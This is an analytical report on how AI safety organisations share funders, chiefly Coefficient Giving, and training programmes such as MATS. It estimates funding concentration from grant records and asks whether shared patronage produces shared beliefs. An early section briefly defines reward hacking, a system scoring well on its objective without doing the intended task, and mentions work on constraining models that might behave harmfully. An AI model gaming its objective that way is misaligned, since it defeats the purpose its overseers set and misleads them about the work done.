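# Shared Funders and Training Programmes in AI Safety, and Whether They Produce Shared Beliefs

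## The groups, the money and the question

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The field includes machine-learning researchers, policy scholars, testers who probe new models for dangerous abilities, and campaigners. They use different methods and work for different employers, but many depend on the same philanthropic money, and many entered the field through the same few fellowships. Governments ask these groups for advice, so it matters whether shared funding and training also lead them to the same beliefs.

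Suppose an official must decide whether to require AI companies to submit their models to outside testing before release. Ten AI safety organisations write to her, all in favour of the rule. She then learns that most of them depend on grants from one funder and hire from the same fellowships. She cannot tell from these ties, or from the matching letters, whether the organisations reached their views independently. Similarly, ten doctors who trained at one medical school and are paid by one health service may agree because each examined the patient, or because they are all repeating what the school taught them.

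Some observers already suspect the second. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, describes funders and researchers who live and work in a handful of buildings, in a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Transformer discloses that its main funder also pays for much of the field. Its criticism of that funder's circle counts a little against the crudest theory, that grants simply buy agreement, though this is only one article.

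### Four subcommunities

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports no consensus on where the field ends. It lists speculative theory about aligning advanced systems with human interests, technical work on robustness and on interpreting models, tests for dangerous capabilities and, increasingly, governance proposals. Any division of the field is therefore rough, but most of what follows concerns four subcommunities, meaning groups with their own methods, employers and outlets.

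Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, and to limit the damage when they do not. Redwood Research, for example, is a non-profit that works on constraining models that might behave harmfully. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's agenda to the philosophical writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned into five research problems. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing the intended task.

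Governance researchers, such as those at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), study the laws, institutions and agreements that could manage AI. Model evaluators test what AI systems can do and how they behave. METR, a non-profit, runs such evaluations on the most advanced models. Advocates press governments to adopt particular policies, as the Center for AI Policy did.

People and projects often move between these kinds of organisation. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a technical group. Thomas Larsen did technical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and then moved to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He also helps to manage a grant-making fund. This overlap matters to an official who counts a letter from each of Larsen's employers as a separate view.

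### The funder and the fellowship

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, in San Francisco. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The partners named it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, according to the encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving*. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but it and GiveWell still share leaders. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's board.

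Open Philanthropy started to support AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It said in the announcement that it wanted to serve many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and it turned its programme areas into funds that other philanthropists can pay into. Good Ventures still supplies most of its money, including most of what goes to AI safety. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has made more than $205 million in AI safety grants since January 2024.

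Good Ventures has the money, and Coefficient Giving largely decides where it goes. Forbes India reports that Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the couple's grants. When another donor pays into a Coefficient Giving fund, the field gains a second source of money, but the same staff still choose the recipients. The couple have also put money into the companies whose models the evaluators test. They gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. They moved the Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna told Forbes India.

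Shared patronage means depending on the same source of money, whether or not the recipients agree with it or with each other. The groups are also tied by training. Research fellowships in AI safety take people who are early in their careers or switching fields, pair them with an established researcher and pay them to do a project. The largest is MATS (originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which about 630 researchers have attended since late 2021. Fellows spend twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, and most of those who apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months get one. Its tracks include technical research, governance and forecasting, and the call for applications *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists mentors from organisations in several subcommunities, including GovAI, Redwood and METR. Alumni have gone on to many of the same organisations, and some to Coefficient Giving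 itself. The two ties overlap because, as Transformer reports, much of this training is funded by donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good.

### What makes an epistemic community

Political scientists have a name for a network of experts who agree and who try to shape policy. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the policy-relevant knowledge in it. Its members have four things in common:

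1. Shared values. They hold principled beliefs that give them a reason to act. In AI safety, one candidate is the belief that preventing a catastrophe deserves priority even when its probability is uncertain.
2. Shared causal beliefs. They agree on what produces the problem, and so on which policies would relieve it. An example would be the belief that competition leads AI companies to spend too little on safety.
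3. Shared tests of validity. They agree on how to weigh and check a claim. AI safety researchers might differ, for instance, on whether a detailed post on the online forum LessWrong deserves as much trust as a peer-reviewed paper.
4. A common policy aim. Haas's phrase is "common policy enterprise", by which he meant a set of practices directed at a set of problems, in the conviction that human welfare will gain. This is looser than support for a particular bill.

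A group needs all four to be an epistemic community. In Haas's scheme, people who share values but not causal beliefs form an interest group or a social movement, and people who share causal beliefs but not values form a discipline or a profession. In his example, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians could be an epistemic community within it. By the same reasoning, machine-learning researchers are a profession, and the question is whether AI safety, or some part of it, is an epistemic community. Ahmed and colleagues applied the term to AI safety in a 2024 ethnography, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises.

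The four criteria describe what members believe and what they are trying to do, not who funded or trained them. A grant or fellowship may cause a belief, result from it, or have nothing to do with it. Groups that share a funder can disagree about nearly everything, and groups can meet all four criteria without a donor or teacher in common. Including shared funding in the definition would assume an answer to the question the official needs to investigate.

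Haas recognised that training and funding could both matter. He wrote that professional training helps give members of an epistemic community access to policymakers and legitimacy in their eyes. He also took up an argument from critical theory and the sociology of science that the leanings of funding agencies influence which research programmes specialists choose. He considered collaboration across countries on a common policy agenda a strong sign of an epistemic community when no material interest bound the people involved. A shared funder gives organisations such an interest. If ten separately financed organisations campaign together, that is good evidence of shared conviction, but ten with the same funder might be acting out of conviction, concern about their next grant, or both.

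Haas also offered a behavioural test. If members of an epistemic community met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, they would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. The test is good in principle but hard to apply to AI safety. Haas observed that institutional ties and informal networks strengthen members' commitments and inhibit them from recanting. In a field where funders, employers and friends overlap, those ties could easily keep people in the debate even after anomalies had undermined their beliefs. Working for a company does not always decide what people believe, though. Haas noted that in the dispute over the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists who worked for industry held to their scientific beliefs against the immediate economic needs of their company.

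Members of an epistemic community can disagree more than the four criteria might suggest. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control and found several factions that shared common ground against intellectual and policy rivals. AI safety's subcommunities could also disagree over methods and remedies and still form one epistemic community. Haas was explicit that such communities supply consensual knowledge and do not necessarily generate truth.

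Later scholarship on epistemic communities gives only limited help with AI safety. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, judged that the concept had not evolved much beyond the 1992 volume, and that most research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, often in single case studies. AI safety is quite different from those groups because it includes lawyers and campaigners as well as scientists, and has one dominant funder.

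### Three explanations for the same agreement

If the ten organisations really do agree, and the people in them believe what they write, at least three things could explain why their agreement coincides with shared funding and fellowships.

Funders and programmes may choose people who already agree with them. This is a selection effect, in which the people chosen already differed from those outside before the grant or fellowship, and were chosen because of that difference. Alternatively, funders and programmes may change what people believe, whether through good arguments, a mentor's example or the wish to stay in favour. When a programme changes its participants' beliefs, this is a training effect. A third possibility is that funders and programmes supply only money and contacts, which let people work full-time on views they would have held anyway, with colleagues they would not otherwise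 have met. In that case the agreement has some other source, such as the evidence that all ten have read.

All three mechanisms seem plausible. MATS says it aims to identify promising individuals, support their development and connect them with organisations in the field, which is nearly a list of the three. The alumni statements in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* include an example of each. Robert Krzyzanowski had a strong interest in alignment before he arrived. Larsen recalls having no view of his own before the programme about which parts of alignment were important, and credits it with giving him a much deeper one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, thinks that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the programme let its founders get to know and trust one another. MATS picked these statements to attract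 applicants, so they show that each mechanism can occur but not how common it is.

The explanations come apart when the funding changes.

| Explanation | If the money stops | If a funder with different views arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Groups shrink or close, and their former staff keep the views they held before the first grant. | It picks different people. The range of views in the field widens, while earlier grantees keep theirs. |
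| Persuasion | People who only went along with the funder drift away from its positions. Sincere converts stay convinced, but newcomers who never took the training agree with them less. | The same people move towards the new funder's positions, and its fellows finish with different views from those they brought. |
| Money and contacts only | Less work gets done and joint projects lapse. The pattern of agreement and dispute stays as it was. | More work gets done, by more people. The pattern of agreement and dispute again stays as it was. |

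A funding cut is a rather weak test of the three explanations. People who always held a view, people who sincerely adopted it during a fellowship and people whom the money merely enabled will all keep holding it for a while after the grant ends. The cut mainly exposes those who were just going along with the view. A new funder separates the explanations better, provided that it chooses recipients by its own judgement. A donor who pays into an existing Coefficient Giving fund would leave the field's opinions unchanged under any of the three explanations.

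Two other comparisons can help distinguish selection from persuasion, which a change of funding cannot do. If selection explains shared beliefs, successful applicants should already hold different views from equally able people whom the funder turned down or who never applied. If persuasion explains them, participants' views should change more during a programme than those of similar people outside it.

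The answer affects how much the official can learn from the ten letters. If thirty of a hundred competent groups that have studied the testing rule favour it, and a funder that also favours it pays ten of those thirty to work on policy, those ten may be the only ones that write to her. She would then see unanimous support for a rule that only a minority of the hundred favour, even though each of the ten may have thought the matter through alone. If the groups were persuaded by their teacher, the letters may be honest and still tell her little beyond the teacher's opinion and the results of any checking each group has done since. If the funder supplied only money and contacts, she has something closer to ten independent opinions, though somewhat fewer because the groups have all read the same papers.

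Shared beliefs very likely come from a mixture of selection and persuasion, and the mixture may differ from one belief to the next. A fellow might arrive already worried about AI (selection), then adopt a mentor's view of which remedy would work (persuasion). Evidence about the source of her worry would then be of little use in explaining her choice of remedy.

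## Measuring how concentrated the funding is

The official with ten letters can ask how much of the field's money comes from its largest funder and how many of the ten groups depend on that funder. The answers may differ, because a funder could supply most of the field's money and give nothing to these groups, or supply little of it and pay for all ten. Grant records give a rough answer to both.

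### From grant records to shared funders

An analyst starts with a list of grants. Several large funders publish theirs, and *Announcing Trace* introduced a database that combines them. Trace belongs to Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects. By November 2026 it covered more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund keeps updating. Where a funder publishes no figure, Trace gives a rough estimate and labels it as one. Some records have large gaps. For example, Trace lists $47 million in lifetime giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors, but itemises only 9% of it. It is safer to check the funder's own record for any organisation that could change the conclusion.

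The analyst then has to match names across the lists. Many projects have no legal entity, so a charity receives money on their behalf. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Ashgro receives the grants for AI Safety Camp, Catalyze Impact and several other projects. Matching on the legal recipient would count these projects as one large grantee, so it is better to match on the project's name.

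Double counting is harder to remove. Money often passes through one funder to another, and a plain sum counts it each time. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants until it closed in August 2026, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online survey updated in January 2025, excludes such gifts from its chart of Open Philanthropy's giving. It also reports that a $20 million safety programme at the US National Science Foundation included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The AI Safety Fund combines money from four AI companies with gifts from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, the investor Jaan Tallinn and other philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner "awarded via Manifund", which a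 careless analyst would count under both names.

Removing a duplicate means choosing whether to credit the original donor or the intermediary. The donor should get the credit if the question is whose money a group depends on, and the intermediary should if the question is whose judgement picked the group.

With clean lists, the analyst can make a table with a row for each recipient and a column for each funder, and enter each grant amount where the two meet. Two recipients share a funder if both have an entry in its column. For a large table, a computer can count the shared funders for every pair of recipients at once. It replaces every amount with 1 and every blank with 0 to get a new table, B, then multiplies B by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped). The number in row *i* and column *j* of the product is the number of funders that recipients *i* and *j* share.

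The table below does this for five real organisations and two sources of money. The Coefficient Giving column draws on Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which reproduces the funder's grant record, on Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*, and on Epoch AI's list of its donors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) names RAND and MATS as grantees but gives no amounts. The other column covers Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round and also gives directly.

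| Recipient | Main work | Coefficient Giving | Jaan Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Technical research | $28.7 million over three years | $0.92 million through SFF |
| RAND | Policy and security research | Grantee, amount not given | $1.02 million through SFF |
| Epoch AI | Data on AI trends, benchmarks | $8.57 million | $0.60 million directly |
| MATS | Research training | Grantee, amount not given | $0.29 million through SFF |
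| London Initiative for Safe AI | Research centre, education | $1.65 million | None listed |

*Dated amounts are for 2025.*

The five organisations form ten pairs. All ten share Coefficient Giving as a funder, and six also share Tallinn. Of these two funders, the London Initiative for Safe AI shares only Coefficient Giving with the others. RAND is a large institution, so the two funders may be paying for different teams there. SFF's money went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

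A funder can support many organisations without being important to them. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended grants to organisations in all four subcommunities, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (technical), GovAI (governance), METR (evaluation) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (advocacy). In a table that records only whether a funder supported an organisation, Tallinn, through SFF, connects the field about as tightly as Coefficient Giving does. But $428,000 of the $548,000 recommended for METR was a pledge to match other donations, which METR would receive only if other donors gave. For GovAI, the matching portion was $696,000 of $756,000. Across the whole round, matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million SFF recommended.

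One simple way to weight the ties by money is to take, for each funder, the smaller of its shares in two recipients' budgets, and add these up. Coefficient Giving supplied about 86% of the dated donations with published amounts that Epoch AI lists for 2025, and Tallinn supplied 6%. If FAR.AI had no donors besides the two in the table, their shares of its budget would be 97% and 3%, and the overlap between the two organisations would be 86% plus 3%, or 89%. FAR.AI surely has other donors, so the true figure is probably lower, but with one grant that large, it would take a lot of other money to change the figure much.

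The table also leaves out who chose the recipients. Twelve people advised Tallinn in 2025, in separate tracks, and each used software to state how useful more money would be to each applicant. Advisers in the main track recommended $14.97 million, those in a track focused on freedom recommended $13.99 million, and those in a track focused on fairness recommended $1.80 million. The remaining $3.58 million came from a calculated average of all the advisers. Nearly all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million came from the freedom track, whose advisers recommended only $7,000 for GovAI. Two groups with the same donor may therefore have been chosen by people with quite different priorities, so an analyst interested in selection would want a column for each track.

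### The effective number of funders

For the field as a whole, a single number can summarise how concentrated the money is. Let xᵢ be the amount that funder *i* gave in a year. Its share is

sᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

Square each share and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The effective number of funders is N = 1/H, where H is the chance that two dollars picked at random from all the money given that year came from the same funder. Economists call H the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. N is 4 when four funders give equal amounts (H = 1/4) and 1 when a single funder gives everything (H = 1).

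The amounts below come from Manifund's bulletin, and Manifund says its figures are often best guesses. Two of the organisations are new to this report: Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 0.5218 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 0.0112 |
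| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 0.0038 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 0.0028 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 0.0007 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 0.0003 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 0.0000 |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 0.5408 |

Coefficient Giving's share is about 72%, and N is 1/0.5408, or about 1.85. The eight funders' money is therefore as concentrated as if it came from slightly fewer than two equal funders. The August 2026 edition of the bulletin had somewhat different amounts for three funders (400 for Coefficient Giving, 10 for AISTOF and 3 for the LTFF), which also give a share of about 72% and an N of about 1.85.

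The table probably counts at least $1.75 million twice, because AISTOF made that much of its 2025 grants through Manifund and each has its own row. Removing the duplicate from Manifund's row changes N from 1.85 to 1.84.

Errors of that size have little effect on N, because the largest share mostly determines it. Suppose Coefficient Giving's 72% is the only correct figure in the table. N would be 1.67 if a single donor gave the other 28%, and would approach its maximum of 1.92 if thousands of small donors did. Coefficient Giving's figure is therefore the most important one to check. The other seven funders by themselves have an effective number of about 4.1.

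Coefficient Giving has said that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and has given this as a reason for other donors to enter the field.

The same formula works for a single recipient. Epoch AI's listed donations for 2025 give an N of about 1.3, which is more concentrated than the field. A single year can also understate how much a group depends on one funder. Coefficient Giving provided 86% of Epoch AI's listed donations in 2025, but 96% of all those with stated amounts since June 2022, including a $22.7 million grant in October 2026. These percentages leave out gifts below $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size and Epoch AI's paid work for clients such as Google DeepMind and the British government. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, a goal Epoch AI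 is far from meeting on donations alone.

### What the published figures miss

Manifund got the $409 million by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. The lists are incomplete. In 2026 they lacked a $160 million grant to Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, although Coefficient Giving had publicly mentioned both. These grants may not count towards 2025, but they show how large a missing grant can be. For 2025, Coefficient Giving later reported committing $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, which is more than the total on its AI fund's published list.

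Other funders disclose less. Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors because, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, this lets it support confidential and more speculative projects. Counting unpublished grants could therefore raise or lower Coefficient Giving's share.

Most databases record the whole of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded, which can distort annual figures. FAR.AI's $28.7 million was for three years, and so was a $25.6 million grant that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, received from Coefficient Giving in 2025. If both are in the $409 million, about $36 million of it was for later years. Spreading the two grants evenly over three years would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 70%. A full correction would also add the 2025 portion of grants from earlier years, which would raise the share slightly. When a funder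 is growing fast, the amount moved to later years is usually larger than the amount added from earlier ones.

The measured concentration also depends on what counts as AI safety. Open Philanthropy filed its grant to the London Initiative for Safe AI under capacity building for global catastrophic risks, so a search limited to AI grants would miss it. Conversely, SFF's $35 million includes about $2.9 million for SecureDNA, SecureBio and Ovelle Bio, which work in biology. Counting only the Navigating Transformative AI Fund would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 67%, but might also exclude training grants that plainly belong.

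The next table shows how much these choices matter. The two rows with an extra $100 million are hypothetical.

| Change to the 2025 figures | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 1.85 |
| Count only its Navigating Transformative AI Fund | 67% | 2.08 |
| Spread the FAR.AI and BlueDot grants over three years | 70% | 1.94 |
| Add $100 million of its own unpublished grants | 76% | 1.67 |
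| Add $100 million from many small donors | 61% | 2.56 |

The second decimal place of N means very little, but it seems safe to conclude that one philanthropic funder dominates. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to half only if the data were missing about $250 million from other donors.

The figures show less clearly who decides where the money goes. Longview's $60 million comes from many donors, so a count by donor would divide it among them. Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 individual donors on their own giving to AI safety. Some of that money may be listed under other names or missing from the figures, and it would raise Coefficient Giving's share if funding were counted by who advises on it. Funders became even harder to separate in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding SFF's main round.

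### Comparing 2025 with earlier years

Older estimates are much smaller. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving at about $46 million in 2023, roughly a ninth of Manifund's figure for 2025. Its total for Open Philanthropy since 2017, in an edition meant to include 2024, is $336 million, which is less than Manifund's figure for 2025 alone.

Some of the increase is real. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it had been slow to see how much more useful technical safety work had become, and had scaled up its funding that year to catch up. The increase varied widely between grantees. FAR.AI received $460,000 in general support in July 2023 and the $28.7 million grant in September 2025. Even spread over three years, the later grant is about twenty times as much per year. Epoch AI received $7.1 million in 2023, $4.1 million in 2024 and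 $8.6 million in 2025. Its funding therefore rose by only a fifth from 2023 to 2025, while Coefficient Giving's apparent total rose ninefold.

The rest of the increase probably comes from differences in what was counted. *An Overview* covers research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, especially existential ones, and excludes work on nearer problems such as privacy and fairness. Manifund adds up two whole funds, which also pay for policy work, training and events. Coefficient Giving also keeps adding grants with earlier dates to its lists, so a count made in January 2025 would have missed some from 2024. Late entries and a narrower scope may also explain why Transformer's figure for Coefficient Giving, more than $205 million since January 2024, is only half of Manifund's figure for 2025.

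The estimates for 2024 are hard to reconcile. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic spending on climate risk in 2023, which it put at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI. SFF gave $41 million in 2024, Longview directed roughly $30 million at most, and the LTFF gave $5–6 million. Even if the total was only $450 million, more than $370 million would have come from Open Philanthropy or from donors outside this group. That is more than *An Overview* counts for Open Philanthropy over its whole history. Coefficient Giving may have used a much wider definition or made a loose comparison. Either way, its implied total should not go into a time series with the other figures.

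Changes in the largest funder's share are somewhat easier to follow. For 2023, the year after the FTX Future Fund collapsed, *An Overview* lists $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the LTFF. Open Philanthropy's share of the total was 57%, and the effective number of funders was 2.1. (Counting its gift to the LTFF as its own funding would raise its share to as much as 61%.) In 2025 the same three funders gave $445 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 92% of that, and the effective number of funders was 1.2. Its share in Manifund's full table is lower, at 72%, only because that table includes five more funders.

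Most of those five existed in 2023, so the 57% is too high as a share of all philanthropy. But it may be too low if *An Overview* left out Open Philanthropy's grants for training and policy. I think these numbers are weak evidence that the money has become more concentrated since 2023, and no evidence that it has become less concentrated.

### Adding companies, governments and universities

All the shares so far leave out what AI companies, governments and universities themselves spend on safety work. For 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates what four companies spent by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. With 10 to 40 safety staff at Anthropic, 5 to 20 each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 5 to 15 at the start-up Conjecture, the total is about $32 million, with a range of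 $19–54 million. Universities add about $11 million, mostly from the National Science Foundation programme, and individual donors add about $2 million. Including all these sums lowers Open Philanthropy's 2023 share from 57% to 37%.

The university figure is very uncertain. The model behind it gives estimates from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much ordinary computer science counts as safety research. *An Overview* also cites an estimate that academia contributes about as much as the whole effective altruism movement. But it suggests that Open Philanthropy and similar funders pay for most of the academic groups that work specifically on AI safety, in which case some university spending is counted twice.

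Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for 2025. If companies, governments and universities spent X million dollars that year, Coefficient Giving's share would be 409/(566 + X). Adding only the 2023 estimates for companies and universities, $43 million, gives 67%. The British government announced £100 million, or about $127 million, for an AI taskforce in 2023. Adding that amount alone, as if it were all spent in one year, would give 59%. The share would fall to half if X were about $252 million and to a third if X were about $661 million.

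*An Overview* assumes a cost of $600,000 per person at OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, $252 million would pay for about 420 safety staff. The paper's highest estimates for the four companies in 2023 add up to 95 safety staff. The companies have grown a great deal since then, so Coefficient Giving quite possibly paid for less than half of all AI safety work in 2025.

For the official, though, company spending is mostly the wrong thing to add, because Anthropic's payroll would not keep a non-profit open if its main donor left. But non-profits and universities can often apply for government grants, as they could for the National Science Foundation programme. Counting all the money would show her who pays for AI safety research. To find out how easily the ten groups could replace their largest funder, she should count the money open to them and then look up each group's own donors.

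## How a dominant funder can shape the groups it pays

Suppose the official looks up the ten groups' donors and finds that eight depend mainly on Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 72% of the AI safety philanthropy that Manifund counted for 2025. She now knows that one funder could close most of the organisations that wrote to her, but not whether that power has changed their letters. A funder can also affect what she reads without asking any group to change its letter.

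A funder might influence what a group studies or what it concludes. If it pays for twelve papers on how to test AI models before release and none on making companies liable for the harm their models cause, it has influenced what people study. All twelve papers may be honest, and some may report that a test does not work. If an author leaves out that result because the funder likes testing, the funder has influenced a conclusion. Influence over topics reflects less badly on the authors, but it can still mislead an official who reads the papers. Finding none on liability, she may assume it is a poor idea when nobody had the money to study it.

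### Five channels of influence

A large funder helps decide which organisations exist. A new non-profit needs money for salaries before it has results to show, and a refusal from the main funder may end the plan. This influence is hard to see because groups that never opened leave little public record. The best evidence would be the funder's rejected applications, which would show whether rejected applicants held different views from grantees and how many found money elsewhere.

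Oliver Habryka described one disputed case in the comments on Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) on the EA Forum. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong and the Berkeley conference venue Lighthaven. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had for years discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and on Lightspeed Grants, a scheme meant to help more donors give. He said he stopped work on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy cut its support for everything Lightcone did except LessWrong. Another commenter thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn, the donor both schemes served, to pay for them. Habryka allowed that leaving this to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision" but said that the informal discouragement had mattered more. An outsider would struggle to tell an ordinary funding refusal from one that kept the field dependent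 on a single funder.

Funders also influence topics through calls for proposals, which list problems they will pay people to work on. Researchers with flexible interests move towards those problems. One could measure this effect by comparing what successful and failed applicants published before and after the call. If only the successful applicants take up the topic, the money probably made the difference. If the failed applicants do too, the topic was probably becoming popular anyway, or writing the application got them interested. Calls mostly affect what people study, but their wording can also favour certain conclusions. For example, a call for ways to make pre-release testing more reliable will attract few papers arguing that such testing is pointless.

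Changes to routine support can have a similar effect. According to an automatic summary posted under *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, in 2024 Open Philanthropy handed its funding of effective altruism student groups to another organisation and ended stipends for student organisers, but kept paying the expenses of AI safety groups. This might well have influenced which kind of group some students chose to run.

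Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, often without a call for applications. Its staff can approach only people they have heard of, and they are more likely to have heard of someone who attended a well-known fellowship or was recommended by an existing grantee. An analyst could record whether anyone at the funder or at an earlier grantee already knew each new grantee's founder, then compare the grants to known founders with those that began as open applications. If the grantees with known founders held a narrower range of views, the funder's search method would be a likely cause, even if nobody intended it.

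Conditions are easier to check because funders write them down. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million to Lightcone over two years. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* lists $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Those terms cover only how the grant is spent. A broader condition covers everything the recipient does, including work that other donors pay for. According to a Lightcone statement that Pollock quotes in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*, Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for any project that did "rationality community building", even as a small part of its work. The rationality community is the network around LessWrong that tries to improve how people reason, and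 many of its members worried about AI early. An organisation under that rule must drop the activity or do without the grant. The rule does not concern research findings, but it could easily affect who is around to produce them.

Finally, grantees may avoid a topic or soften a paragraph without being asked, because they expect the funder to dislike it. No document records the choice. To detect it, a researcher would need to interview grantees confidentially, compare early drafts with published versions, or compare people's anonymous answers with their public statements.

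In AI safety, funders' preferences can shape groups at two levels, because grantees anticipate what Coefficient Giving's staff will approve and the staff anticipate what Good Ventures will approve. Habryka claims in the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that from about mid-2023 or early 2024, a project had to be *obviously* safe for Dustin Moskovitz's reputation to get funded. He says the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided. If Habryka is right, the field was avoiding some projects that Moskovitz would have funded.

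### What nuclear policy analysts said about their donors

The best evidence on anticipation comes from research on nuclear weapons policy. In *No such thing as a free donation*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) asked whether donors with a stake in nuclear weapons narrow what foreign policy think tanks say about those weapons.

Egeland and Pelopidas first looked at who funds foreign policy and defence think tanks. They took the top 40 in each of those two categories of a 2017 index, which gave 53 organisations after overlaps. They dropped seven that published too little about their funding and one that worked mainly on corruption. Of the remaining 45, 58% listed donations from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, 91% listed donations from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and 56% listed both. Egeland and Pelopidas say that every think tank had at least one of these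 ties, although the percentages account for only about 93% of them (58 + 91 − 56). The others may be among the nine think tanks that belonged to such governments or had formal links to them.

This part of the study is weaker evidence than it seems. It counted 39 governments as nuclear interests, including every NATO member, so a grant from Norway's foreign ministry qualified. Some donations were tiny. The published accounts also rarely showed whether a gift went to the think tank's work on nuclear weapons or to another part of the organisation.

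The interviews that Egeland and Pelopidas conducted in 2020 and 2021 are more useful. They spoke to nine current or former think tank analysts and four grant managers, two from governments, one from a defence contractor and one from a foundation. All but one or two of the analysts said they had censored themselves, and all nine considered self-censorship a problem in the field. When asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, one analyst answered "all the time".

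Donors seldom interfered directly, but interviewees described some cases. A senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee's think tank went bankrupt when its largest donor, a government, suddenly withdrew. The interviewee was sure the think tank's critical work on nuclear deterrence was the reason.

Several funders were frank about their aims. The contractor's grant manager said the company hoped recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests, and expressed little interest in the research itself. A former manager at a foreign ministry said recipients knew they might get nothing next time if they were "very disloyal". Some donors had more ordinary motives, such as getting invited to meetings or associating their name with a respected institute.

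The grantees disagreed about what protects independence. One thought having several donors with conflicting interests forced analysts to water down their arguments until they had no substance, while another thought several donors gave analysts more freedom. A third reported considerable freedom within certain limits, and was reassured that the main funder could not easily withdraw its money. If secure funding has the same effect in AI safety, multi-year grants such as the one to FAR.AI should reduce self-censorship, at least until renewal comes near. An interviewee with more than 15 years in leadership posts said they had kept their integrity and had probably lost potential donors as a result.

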